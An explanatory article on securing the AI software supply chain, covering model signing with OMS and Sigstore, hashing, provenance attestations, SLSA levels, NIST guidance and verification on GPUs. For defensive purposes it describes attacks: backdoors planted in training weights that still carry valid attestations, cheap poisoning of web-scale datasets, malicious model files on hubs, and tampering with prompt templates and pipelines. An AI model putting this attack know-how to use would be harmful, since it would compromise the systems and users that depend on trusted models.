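# Securing AI software: code signing, dependency checks and explainable AI in incident investigations

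## What has to be protected, and what each practice does

Software supply chain security covers how a program is made and delivered: the code its developers write, the packages they borrow from other people, the machines that build it, and the sites from which users download it. In 2020 intruders planted a Trojan horse in the update process for SolarWinds network software and opened backdoors in thousands of companies and in the US government. Log4Shell, a year later, was a flaw in Log4j, a logging package for Java programs that sat as many as twelve layers deep in other people's software. One of the package's features let a stranger run code on a distant machine by typing text into a web form, though nobody had tampered with the package. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), uses the two cases to distinguish attacks, where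 someone alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are often honest mistakes.

A team building an AI system usually starts from a model that another organisation trained, on data the team has never seen, and runs it with hundreds of third-party packages. If the system later causes harm, an investigator has to establish which files were running, whether anyone had altered them, and why the model produced the output it did. To answer the last question, investigators use explainable AI, a family of methods for working out what led a model to a particular output.

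### One application, from data to use

A company that makes kitchen appliances might want an assistant to answer its customers' questions. An artifact is any file or set of files that goes into the assistant or that the company ships as part of it, such as a software package, a dataset or a model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sorts the software that handles artifacts into four layers: data acquisition, model training, inference (running the finished model), and a shared substrate of containers, build systems and monitoring tools that the other layers rely on.

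The company first gathers old support conversations and product manuals. The artifacts at this stage are the raw documents, snapshots of the sources, and a record of each item's source and arrival time. Staff label good and bad answers and scripts remove duplicates to produce a training dataset. The engineers also need a tokenizer, a file of rules for splitting text into the units a model processes. The same tokenizer must be used when the model is trained and when it is run.

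Training a model from scratch costs too much for most firms, so the company downloads a base model. The model's main artifact is its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The engineers then fine-tune the model on the support data. With LoRA, a common method, they leave the downloaded weights unchanged and train a small add-on file, called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact base weights used to train it. Tracking software stores the settings, dataset references and test scores of each training run.

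Next, the engineers package the model. They quantize it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper machines. This can change some of its answers. They then convert it to the format their serving software reads, and pack that software and its libraries into a container image, a bundle they can start on any suitable server.

Deployment adds artifacts that training did not produce: the prompt template that frames each customer's question, a searchable index of the manuals, filter rules that block unwanted answers, and a serving configuration that routes customers to different model versions. Once customers use the system, it logs their questions, the retrieved passages and its answers. The company may use these logs in the next round of training, so a bad input in March can affect the model's weights in June.

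AI systems depend on a great deal of other people's code. To measure it, Cesarano and Monperrus picked 48 open-source projects with documented production use, at least one for each role in such a system. They traced the projects' dependencies, meaning the other software a program needs to run, including whatever that software needs in turn. The projects declare 4,664 packages directly, and indirect dependencies bring the total to 11,508. Together with the projects themselves, these packages contain about 392 million lines of code. For each line an operator chose, there are nearly four more that the operator did not choose. The totals depend on the choice of projects, and few products would use all 48, but the count also leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ code and anything that loads only at run time, such as graphics drivers.

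### Hashes, signatures and the places files come from

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file, from a one-line script to a 100-gigabyte model, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single byte gives a completely different one, and no one has published a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. Users can detect a corrupted or substituted download by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one. This works only if the published hash is genuine, and an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash.

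A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that hash and that the file still matches it. A valid signature does not mean the file is safe, because a careless publisher can sign a flawed program and someone who steals the private key can sign any file.

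Developers get most artifacts from a few large public sites. Package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, store released packages by name and version number, and an installer fetches the requested package with all its dependencies. Model hubs do the same for models and datasets. Hugging Face is the main hub for downloadable models.

Developers normally publish to the registry through an automated build pipeline (called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery). When a developer submits a change, the pipeline fetches the dependencies, runs the tests, assembles the release and uploads it. To do this, it needs passwords and keys to the registry, the hub and often the company's live servers, so anyone who controls the pipeline can publish under the company's name.

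### Training as a build, and where the comparison fails

Programmers call the step from source code to finished program a build. Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build broadly, as a transformation of input artifacts and some parameters into output artifacts. Training a model is also a build under that definition, with the datasets and base model as dependencies and the weights as the output.

The comparison is useful because ordinary software already has tools for builds. A developer can sign weights as she would sign a program and list datasets alongside packages. She can also keep provenance, a record of where an artifact came from and how it was made, and have the build system issue that record as a signed statement called an attestation. If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned or unlicensed material, a company with good provenance can find the models trained on it, much as it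 would find the programs that contain Log4j.

Given the same source and tools, a well-designed build of ordinary software produces an identical file every time, so an outsider can rebuild the program and compare hashes to detect a tampered release. This check does not work for trained models, because two training runs of the same recipe end in different weights. Graphics processors add numbers in varying order, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, working from left to right, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Such differences build up over millions of training steps.

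Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input. The poisoned weights leave the cluster with valid attestations. An outsider who repeats the training on clean machines gets a different hash, but the hashes would have differed even without the attack.

They call training inherently non-reproducible, which is too strong for small jobs, because frameworks such as PyTorch have deterministic settings that can make a run repeatable on identical hardware and software, though slower. Training large models across thousands of processors is non-reproducible in practice, and few outsiders could afford to rerun it. Their most workable suggestion is to split the pipeline. Data cleaning, file conversion and quantization can run deterministically, so outsiders can check those steps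 by hash and need to rely on a signed statement only for the training step.

Weights are also harder to review than code. A reviewer can read a script or a prompt template and work out roughly what it will do, but nobody can do that with several billion numbers. Comparing two versions of the weights byte by byte shows that they differ, but not whether the newer model refuses more requests or has acquired a backdoor. Faults therefore tend to go unnoticed. Ordinary software with a mismatched part usually crashes, whereas the appliance assistant may go on returning plausible answers with its adapter on the wrong base weights. Customers who rent a model through a company's interface cannot even inspect the file. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study that tested GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers and found that it got 84% right in the first test and 51% three months later.

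A model can also descend from other models. A merged model combines the weights of several others. A distilled model learns by imitating the outputs of a larger one, so it depends on both the larger model and the dataset used for the imitation. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, two established schemes for recording build steps, assume a single parent and a repeatable process. They overstate the difference between models and ordinary software on the first point, since an ordinary program also combines many libraries, and Chaudhuri and colleagues' definition of a build allows any number of inputs. The greater difficulty is that a model's parents often belong to different organisations, which have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose information, and that nobody can regenerate a missing record by repeating the work.

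In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, which matches five billion images with captions, included 1,008 items of child sexual abuse material. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing, where feasible, the models trained on the dataset, but nobody had a list of them.

### Where an attacker can get in

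The appliance assistant can be attacked at every stage of its life cycle. A draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), open for comment until 18 December, also sorts attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage. An intruder in the code repository, or an employee with a grudge, can slip a change into the source code. An attacker can also bypass the company altogether by taking over a package somewhere in the dependency tree and waiting for the next update.

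In early 2026 attackers used a dependency to reach the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models through one interface. They then published a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials and login keys. Signatures are a poor defence against this kind of attack, because a malicious version built by a genuine pipeline carries a genuine signature.

Anyone who can change a web page that a crawler will visit can alter the datasets built from that crawl. Cesarano and Monperrus cite two results by Nicholas Carlini and co-workers. One is that poisoning a web-scale dataset was practical for $60. The other is that contaminating 0.01% of the examples was enough to install a backdoor during contrastive training, which teaches a model to match images with text. A malicious annotator can also corrupt a dataset's labels, and a buggy labelling script can do the same damage.

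Model files can contain ordinary malware as well as bad behaviour. In February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran hostile code on any machine that loaded them. A model with a trained-in backdoor is harder to detect, since it can pass the usual accuracy tests and misbehave only on inputs the attacker picks. At deployment, an intruder can change what customers see without touching the model, by editing the prompt template, loosening the filter rules or changing the routing configuration. The hash of the released model will still match.

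### Which practice answers which question

No one practice covers all of these openings. Engineers and investigators rely on four, and each has a blind spot.

| Practice | Question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Who released this, and has it changed? | Whether the publisher's own systems were clean |
| Dependency checking | What is inside, and is any of it known to be bad? | Flaws and malware that nobody has reported yet |
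| Provenance | Where did it come from, and by what steps? | Whether the signed record is true, and what training put into the weights |
| Explanation methods | Why did it do that? | Whether the explanation matches what the model actually computed |

Suppose the assistant tells a customer to put a metal tray in the microwave. The investigator checks signatures to learn whether the model on the server is the one the company released. She uses the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components, to look for known flaws in the serving software. She checks the provenance to find out which dataset and base model were used to produce the weights. An explanation method may then point to a badly worded passage in a retrieved manual. This step comes last because an explanation computed on different weights from the ones that answered the customer is of little use.

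### NIST's framework and its AI profile

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, sets out what software producers should do to secure their software. NIST published the final version as Special Publication 800-218 on 3 February 2022. The framework's practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation (PO), protecting the software (PS), producing well-secured software (PW) and responding to vulnerabilities (RV). They describe outcomes and leave the choice of tools to the organisation.

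Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extended the framework to AI. This profile, SP 800-218A, became final in July 2024. An executive order of President Biden's had called for it; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remains in force as voluntary guidance. These are the tasks that bear most directly on signing, component checks and records:

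| Task | Recommendation for AI models | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PS.2.1 | Provide hashes or signatures for a model, its components and its documentation, and sign changes to the model | Medium |
| PW.4.4 | Before using acquired models, datasets or adapters, verify their integrity and provenance, then scan and test them | High |
| PW.3.1 | Analyse training data for poisoning and tampering before use | High |
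| PW.3.2 | Track the provenance of training data, and document which data has none | Medium |
| PS.3.1 | Archive each release, with documentation of the entire training process | Low |
| PS.3.2 | Track the provenance of a model and its derivatives, including the libraries and pipelines behind it | Medium |

The low priority for archives looks like a mistake for any organisation that expects to investigate an incident. Booth and colleagues themselves note, under the task on root causes, that reviewing training data after the fact can help to find them, which is possible only if the company has kept the data. The numbering can also confuse readers, because the AI profile uses PW.3 for training data, while in the general framework PW.3 is a retired heading whose contents have moved elsewhere.

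The profile covers development, including building a model into other software, but not deployment or operation, although it does recommend logging all of a model's inputs and outputs. Some newer guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA goes further. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written for developers and testers of highly capable agents, includes a voluntary practice on collecting and retaining evidence.

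NIST is revising the general framework. It published a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft adds a practice on continuous improvement (PO.6) and another on reliable updates (PS.4), which includes the ability to roll back a bad update. Under PW.4.4, it now also suggests regular checks on whether a third-party library has changed owners. Version 1.1 and the 2024 AI profile were still the final versions on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, as updated on 13 April 2026.

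## Signing a model and verifying the signature

NIST's AI profile recommends hashes or signatures for models but leaves the format to the developer. The main candidate is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that maintains security tools for open-source software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented the file format as a standard that other tools can adopt.

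Open models need signatures because most users download them from a hub rather than from the people who trained them. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, that this arrangement carries serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker can replace a model with malware, and a publisher can train on poisoned data or with a vulnerable version of a framework. Checking the signature can reveal a replaced model but not poisoned data, since a model trained on such data still verifies. They therefore also propose that publishers prove properties of their datasets.

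### From a folder of files to a signature

A downloaded language model is usually a folder containing weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer and documentation. If the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine a signed tokenizer from one release with signed weights from another, and every signature will still pass. Signing the whole folder as one block prevents this, but a user who needs a single file then has to download and hash everything. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes both problems. OMS avoids them by hashing each file separately and signing the list of hashes.

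1. **Hash every file.** The software uses SHA-256 by default and also supports two faster functions, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, part of the tool's documentation, it skips the bookkeeping files of the version-control program git. It stops with an error if it meets a symbolic link (a pointer to a file elsewhere), unless the user allows links.
2. **Build the manifest.** This is the list of file paths with their hashes. The software writes it in one fixed layout, because the same list in a different order would have a different hash.
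3. **Wrap the manifest in a signed statement.** The list goes into an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about files. The software signs the statement and puts both into an envelope format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
4. **Store the bundle.** The software adds what a verifier will need, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as one small file, by default *model.sig*. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works for any model format.

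The private key signs only a short list of file hashes, however large the model is. A publisher who changes one configuration file has to rehash that file and sign the new list, but can reuse the other hashes.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS as part of a larger plan. A publisher could sign a claim about a model's hash, its training process or its score on a benchmark. The signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't prove it true, and a customer who catches a publisher in a false claim can stop trusting that publisher. The guidance describes three levels of maturity: signing the files, linking a model's signature to those of its base model and datasets, and signing records detailed enough for software to enforce company policy based on them. When the guidance was published, the OMS software covered the lowest level,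 and its developers planned to add provenance later.

CoSAI recommends that the publisher sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between training and release. A second signature at publication records that the release followed the approved process. Fine-tuning, distilling or quantizing a model makes a new artifact that needs its own signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about the gap between signed weights and their quantized version.

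### What the verifier checks

With version 1.1.1 of the tool, the two commands look like this:

```
model_signing sign assistant-model
model_signing verify assistant-model --signature model.sig \
    --identity SIGNER --identity_provider PROVIDER
```

The second command runs three checks. The software tests the signature on the manifest, using the public key or certificate in the bundle. It compares the signer with the one the user named. Then it hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest, and every file has to match. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a packaged version of the tool, does the hashing last. This order makes sense because the other checks take a fraction of a second and can reject a model from the wrong signer before the software reads 140 GB of weights.

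The appliance company's model folder might hold three files. Suppose an intruder changes one byte of the weights on the company's server. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on the server | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e…a4 | 7c1e…a4 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | 02d9…5f | 02d9…5f | Yes |
| model.safetensors | e83b…10 | 5af6…c7 | No |

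The signature is still valid because the intruder has not changed the manifest, and the signer is still the company. But the hash comparison fails, so the software rejects the whole model.

A more careful intruder also writes the new hash, 5af6…c7, into the manifest. All three files now match the manifest, but the signature fails because the company signed a different version. The intruder can then sign the new manifest with a new key and put the matching public key in the bundle. The signature and the hashes now both pass, and only the check on the signer's identity stops the model from loading. A verifier who skips that check knows only that someone signed the files, and that could be the intruder.

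Red Hat demonstrated a simpler case with IBM's Granite model by deleting its configuration file after signing. Verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch". This wording can mislead an investigator, because the signature was valid but the folder no longer matched the list.

Maruseac and colleagues recommend verifying a model's signature when the model arrives at a hub, when a team picks it for deployment and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model. CoSAI adds a check immediately before the software loads the model into memory, which catches changes made on the company's own disks.

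### Keyless signing, self-held keys and certificates

Whoever holds a private key can sign as its owner, so a publisher has to guard the key for as long as anyone trusts it. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids the long-lived key. The name "keyless" is slightly wrong, because a key exists for a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a training pipeline:

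1. The pipeline, or a developer, logs in with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a short-lived token that proves the login.
2. The signing software makes a new key pair and sends the public key with the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the key to the login identity and expires within minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
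4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record to which it can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. The bundle includes proof of the entry.

A verifier may receive the model years after the certificate expired. The log entry shows that the publisher signed the model while the certificate was valid, so the verifier can still accept the signature.

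The log is also meant to expose misuse. An insider with access to the company's login can still sign a model, but the log will contain a public entry for it. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it writes that the log stops a dishonest employee from releasing models under the company's name. Someone at the company has to notice the entry, so Red Hat's documentation tells publishers to watch the log for their own identity. Because the log is public, it can also reveal that a company is signing something it hasn't announced yet. Companies that want to avoid this can run a private copy of Sigstore.

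OMS accepts ordinary keys and certificates as well:

| Method | How the verifier recognises the signer | Main risk | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless signing | Login identity and identity provider | Someone takes over the account or the pipeline | Open-source publishers and automated pipelines with internet access |
| Self-held key | A public key obtained beforehand | Someone steals the key, and users have no standard way to learn of it | Small groups, isolated networks, testing |
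| Organisational certificate | A chain of certificates ending in one the verifier already trusts | Someone steals the key or obtains a false certificate | Companies that already run a certificate authority |

A publisher that holds its own signing key should keep it in a hardware device that makes signatures without releasing the key. The OMS software supports such devices through the PKCS #11 interface. The publisher also needs a plan for replacing the signing key, a list of the people who may use it, and a way to give users the public key other than through the site hosting the model.

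Theft of a signing key does the most damage when the publisher holds the key itself and no log records its signatures. The thief can sign a malicious model and backdate the signature to last year. Users cannot tell that model from last year's genuine releases, so they have to distrust all of them. With a log or a trusted timestamp, they can keep trusting signatures made before the theft.

The SolarWinds attack is a poor example of a leaked signing key, though CoSAI uses it as one. SolarWinds itself signed the tampered update, and a different kind of key would not have prevented that.

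Keyless signing is the better default for most publishers of open models, mainly because few research teams are good at keeping a signing key secure for ten years. A vendor with paying customers and an existing certificate authority has less reason to change. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) recommends keys or certificates for clusters cut off from the internet, because they cannot reach Sigstore's public services.

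### How long the hashing takes

Hashing the model takes nearly all of the signing time, since the signature itself takes only milliseconds. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight is about 140 GB, so a processor core that hashes 1 GB per second needs about 140 seconds to hash it.

Several cores can share the hashing. By default the OMS software hashes whole files, so extra cores help if the weights come in thirty files but not if they come in one. For large files, it can cut the data into 1 GB shards and list a hash for each. Eight cores hash 140 shards in 18 rounds, or about 18 seconds. BLAKE3 divides the work within each file, so it needs no shards.

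Eighteen seconds assumes that the disk can deliver 8 GB per second, and many cannot. Kliukovkin measured the cost on a rented cloud server whose disk was limited to about 0.13 GB per second:

| Procedure | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Download, hashing the data as it arrives | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download, then read the files again to hash them | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

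Hashing during the download added no measurable time. Hashing afterwards added 53%, almost twenty minutes, for the 140 GB model, because the server had to read it all back from a slow disk. It added only 7% for the 14 GB model, which still fitted in the server's memory. These results come from one machine with nearby storage, and Kliukovkin wrote the proposal they support, but the explanation is simple enough to apply to other systems. If verification is slow, an operator should check the disk before looking for a faster hash function.

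### Sentry: checking on the graphics processor

If a model is checked only at download, an insider can change the files before a server loads them, which may be weeks later. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for sabotaging one of its AI projects. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions the case as a reason to verify a model every time it loads. The system it describes hashes the weights after they reach the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), immediately before use.

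An ordinary hash function processes a file in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. This is slow on a GPU, which is designed to do thousands of small jobs at once. Sentry therefore uses a Merkle tree. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes all the blocks at the same time. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. A change to any block changes this final hash.

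The layers of a model are scattered in GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying all the layers into one contiguous region before hashing them needed as much extra memory as the model itself, 8.6 GB for their largest. Hashing each layer separately needed 54 MB and lets an investigator see which layer has changed, but it was slow for models with many small layers. Hashing the layers in place, using a lookup table of their addresses, also needed 54 MB and was usually the fastest.

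Sentry's largest reported speedup over a processor running the usual Sigstore procedure is 269 times, measured on the largest model, GPT2-XL, with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the speedup on the same graphics card ranged from 1.1 to 30 times. The comparison also favours Sentry because the processor had 64 cores but hashed its data in sequence, and hashing shards in parallel would have narrowed the gap.

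Datasets are harder to check, because training software shuffles the examples and often mixes data from several providers. An ordinary hash of the shuffled data would never match the one the provider signed. Sentry hashes each example and adds up the results:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here h is an ordinary hash function, and "mod q" means that the sum starts again from zero whenever it reaches q. If three examples had hashes of 37, 85 and 60 and q were 100, the total would be 82 regardless of the order in which they were added. Sentry keeps a running total for each provider and compares it with the signed value after all the examples have passed through.

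With small batches, the share of data-processing time spent on authentication fell from 41% to 13% for a set of images and from 76% to 5% for a set of texts. However, the total is complete only at the end of the first pass through the data, and by then the model has already trained on any poisoned example. The team can discard the run but can't recover the computing time. Sums of hashes also have to be much longer than ordinary hashes to resist forgery. Sentry's are 64 bytes, while the Facebook design it follows uses 2,048, so a production version would need a longer and somewhat slower hash.

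Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than 8.6 GB. A 140 GB model would not fit on the 48 GB card they mainly used. Sentry's tree hashes also differ from the file hashes in a normal OMS manifest, so a publisher would have to sign with Sentry's method before users could verify with it. The ordinary tool is enough for a company that verifies at download and controls access to its disks.

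### How a signed model can still be the wrong one

Anyone with an email account can make a valid Sigstore signature, so a valid signature may not be the publisher's. The OMS software has no default setting for verification, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, and the user has to state whose signature to accept. Users often copy that name from the model's page on the hub, but an attacker who has taken over the page can change both the files and the name. The company should instead get the expected identity from another source, such as the publisher's own website or a contract, and store it in its configuration. An automated pipeline's identity typically includes the code repository, the workflow file and the branch. A rule that accepts any identity from the right organisation will also accept signatures from its test workflows.

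**Files outside the signature.** Verification fails if the folder contains an extra file that is not on the ignore list. Publishers sometimes exclude documentation so that they can correct it without signing again, which is harmless if no program reads the documentation. Signing only the weights is riskier. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata around a model, which many deployments leave unsigned because staff edit them often. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs blocks this attack. The appliance company would therefore have to sign its prompt template again after every edit, which is a nuisance, but the template affects the answers as much as the weights do.

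Signing does not stop someone from replacing a model with an older signed version. Suppose the company signed a model in January, found in March that it gave dangerous advice about microwaves, and signed a corrected one. The January signature is still valid, so someone who controls the storage can put the old model back, and it will pass all three checks. CoSAI writes that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which may be true, but restoring an old model doesn't alter it. Kliukovkin suggests tying the policy to the model's name and version as well as its signer, and lists proof of freshness as an open problem. The simplest protection is to record the hash of the exact release the company has approved and accept nothing else, though staff then have to update the hash with every release.

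A "signed" badge on a hub does not protect users who don't check the signature. Verification also has to block the model when the check cannot be completed. An attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature, and a server that only warns about a missing signature will load the replacement. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe, a widely used system for running models, stops the server from starting if the signature is missing or the verifier crashes. This lets an attacker keep the service offline by deleting the signature, a drawback he accepts. His proposal also has a warning mode for companies that are still introducing signatures, but he says this mode provides no protection.

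### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, including a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA uses its own certificate, and under its instructions users download that certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the models. A careful customer would therefore save a copy, confirm it through another channel and use the saved copy from then on.

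Checking a model is mostly up to the customer. NVIDIA's packaged models automatically compare their files with checksums, which catches damaged downloads. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure with half a dozen manual steps. The customer looks up the model version, downloads it into a folder and verifies the folder. The procedure does not ensure that the running container uses the verified files.

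IBM signs Granite models through its own identity provider, and IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Google's security team has tried another approach with Kaggle, a hub that Google owns. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype, in which the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, verifies it and displays the result. Authors do nothing extra, which is probably the only way to get most of them to sign. However, a signature made at upload cannot reveal tampering between training and upload, and users have to trust the hub to sign what the author sent.

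For servers, one tool enforces verification on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains that the tool runs the check before the main program and prevents the program from starting if the check fails. The tool covers only workloads that carry a particular label when they start, so a team that forgets the label gets no check and no warning. Sigstore introduced it as an early version still in rapid development. In July 2026, Kliukovkin still described enforcement on the download path as manual.

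The signing software is usable but young. Sigstore released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) on 10 October 2025 with the development status "Alpha", and Red Hat released its packaged version in April 2026 as a technology preview. The number of signed models is a poor measure of protection. The share of deployed models whose signatures someone checked would be more useful, but NVIDIA's announcement does not include it.

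### Signatures that have to last

An investigator in 2032 may need to prove which model a company released in 2026, and by then the model's signature may no longer be secure. The documentation for Red Hat's packaged tool describes signing with elliptic-curve keys, whose security depends on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in practice but a large quantum computer could. Anyone who solved it could work out the private key from the public key and sign anything with it.

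Known quantum methods weaken SHA-256 but do not break it, so the hashes in an old manifest would still identify the files. However, the signature would no longer prove who had approved the list. A forger could make a new manifest for a different model and give it an old date.

Proof that the genuine signature existed before the break would distinguish it from a later forgery. A timestamp or a copy held by a third party can provide this proof. So can an entry in a transparency log, if independent parties kept copies of the log's earlier state. While the old signatures are still trustworthy, the publisher can also verify its old models and sign the same manifests again with a newer algorithm. The manifests are small, so signing is quick even for a large archive. Most of the time goes into hashing the files again to check that they still match.

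In August 2024, NIST published two standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The security of ML-DSA depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions and is slower. Their smallest signatures take 2,420 and 7,856 bytes respectively, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size matters for a web server that sends thousands of signatures a second, but not for one signature on a 140 GB model. SLH-DSA is a reasonable choice for models that a company keeps as evidence, because it relies on the fewest assumptions.

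NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 proposes disallowing elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. A company that expects to keep today's releases as evidence for that long should plan to sign those releases' manifests again well before then.

Publishers still have good reason to sign with the present tools, since an unsigned model is easier to replace than one with an ageing signature. They also have reason to list where they use each algorithm and to avoid building one into systems they cannot update. The OMS format allows for different kinds of keys, but Red Hat's April 2026 release accepts only elliptic-curve keys from hardware devices. Some general signing products already support post-quantum algorithms. Keyfactor's *Code Signing with Client-side Hashing* describes a signing server that supports ML-DSA and lets users compute the hash on their own machines. Until model-signing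 tools add similar support, a publisher can keep the OMS signature for current users and store a separate ML-DSA or SLH-DSA signature of the same manifest beside it.

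## Protecting the pipeline that builds and signs a release

Most publishers sign releases in the build pipeline. The pipeline signs whatever it builds, including code that an intruder has altered, so a signature is only as trustworthy as the pipeline that produces it.

Publishers restrict who can change, start and approve a release. They also publish a record of each build so that outsiders can compare it with what they expected. On 21 October 2026, an attacker got past the restrictions at LiteLLM, and the project's own pipeline signed and published malware.

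### What the SLSA build levels guarantee

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a specification maintained by OpenSSF for grading how well a build resists tampering. Its build track has four levels:

| Level | What the publisher does | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No guarantee |
| 1 | Follows a consistent build process and publishes provenance | A way to spot mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong commit; the record is easy to forge |
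| 2 | Builds on a hosted platform, which writes and signs the provenance itself | A way to detect changes made to the file or its record after the build |
| 3 | Uses a platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the provenance-signing key away from build scripts | Protection against a build script that forges its own record or interferes with another build |

Level 3 improves on level 2 mainly by protecting the signing key, because the platform signs from a place that code running in the build cannot reach. A build runs a lot of third-party code, including test tools and installation scripts. At level 2, a malicious script might reach the key and sign a false record.

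No SLSA build level guarantees that the source code is safe, or that it is the code the publisher intended to use. SLSA version 1.2 (2025) added a separate source track, whose highest level requires two trusted people to agree to each change. A build level also covers only the artifact itself, so a package built at level 3 can contain dependencies built at level 0.

Level 3 is hard to reach for model training. A training job may run for weeks on machines where the research team has administrator access, so the team could alter any record made there. Packaging and quantizing the finished weights are short jobs that a hosted platform can run, so a company can start with those.

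### Reading a provenance attestation

A provenance attestation uses the in-toto statement layout, as a model signature does, but describes a build as well as listing hashes. For the appliance company's assistant, the main fields might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | assistant-2.4.whl, SHA-256 9d41…c2 | Identifies the file that the build produced |
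| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | Tells software how to read the other fields |
| External parameters | appliance-co/releaser, release.yml, branch main | Records what the person starting the build could choose |
| Resolved dependencies | appliance-co/assistant, commit 4be7…19 | Records the source code and other files that the build fetched |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | Identifies the platform that the user has to trust |
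| Metadata | Run number, start and finish times | Helps an investigator find the build log |

A user first checks the signature on the attestation and compares the subject's hash with the downloaded file's hash. The user then compares the builder, the workflow and the source with the values expected for that product. People often skip this second comparison, but it is the only one of these checks that catches an accurate attestation for a build from an attacker's repository.

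The source field in the provenance may identify the release workflow correctly but leave out the code it packaged. SLSA requires the external parameters to be complete at level 3, but lets the list of resolved dependencies be incomplete at every level. Many companies keep the release workflow and the product's code in separate repositories, which is sensible because fewer people then need access to the workflow. GitHub's standard attestation tool records the repository and commit that the workflow runs from. If the workflow then downloads code from a second repository, the tool does not add that repository to the record.

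### Trusted publishing and attestations on PyPI

A pipeline that uploads to PyPI used to need a long-lived token, stored where the build could read it. Attackers stole such a token from LiteLLM's build machine in March 2026, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, removes the stored token:

1. The project's owner registers a publisher with PyPI by giving the repository, the workflow file and, optionally, a GitHub environment (a named set of approval rules).
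2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI compares that identity with the registered publisher and returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.
4. The workflow uploads the package with that token.

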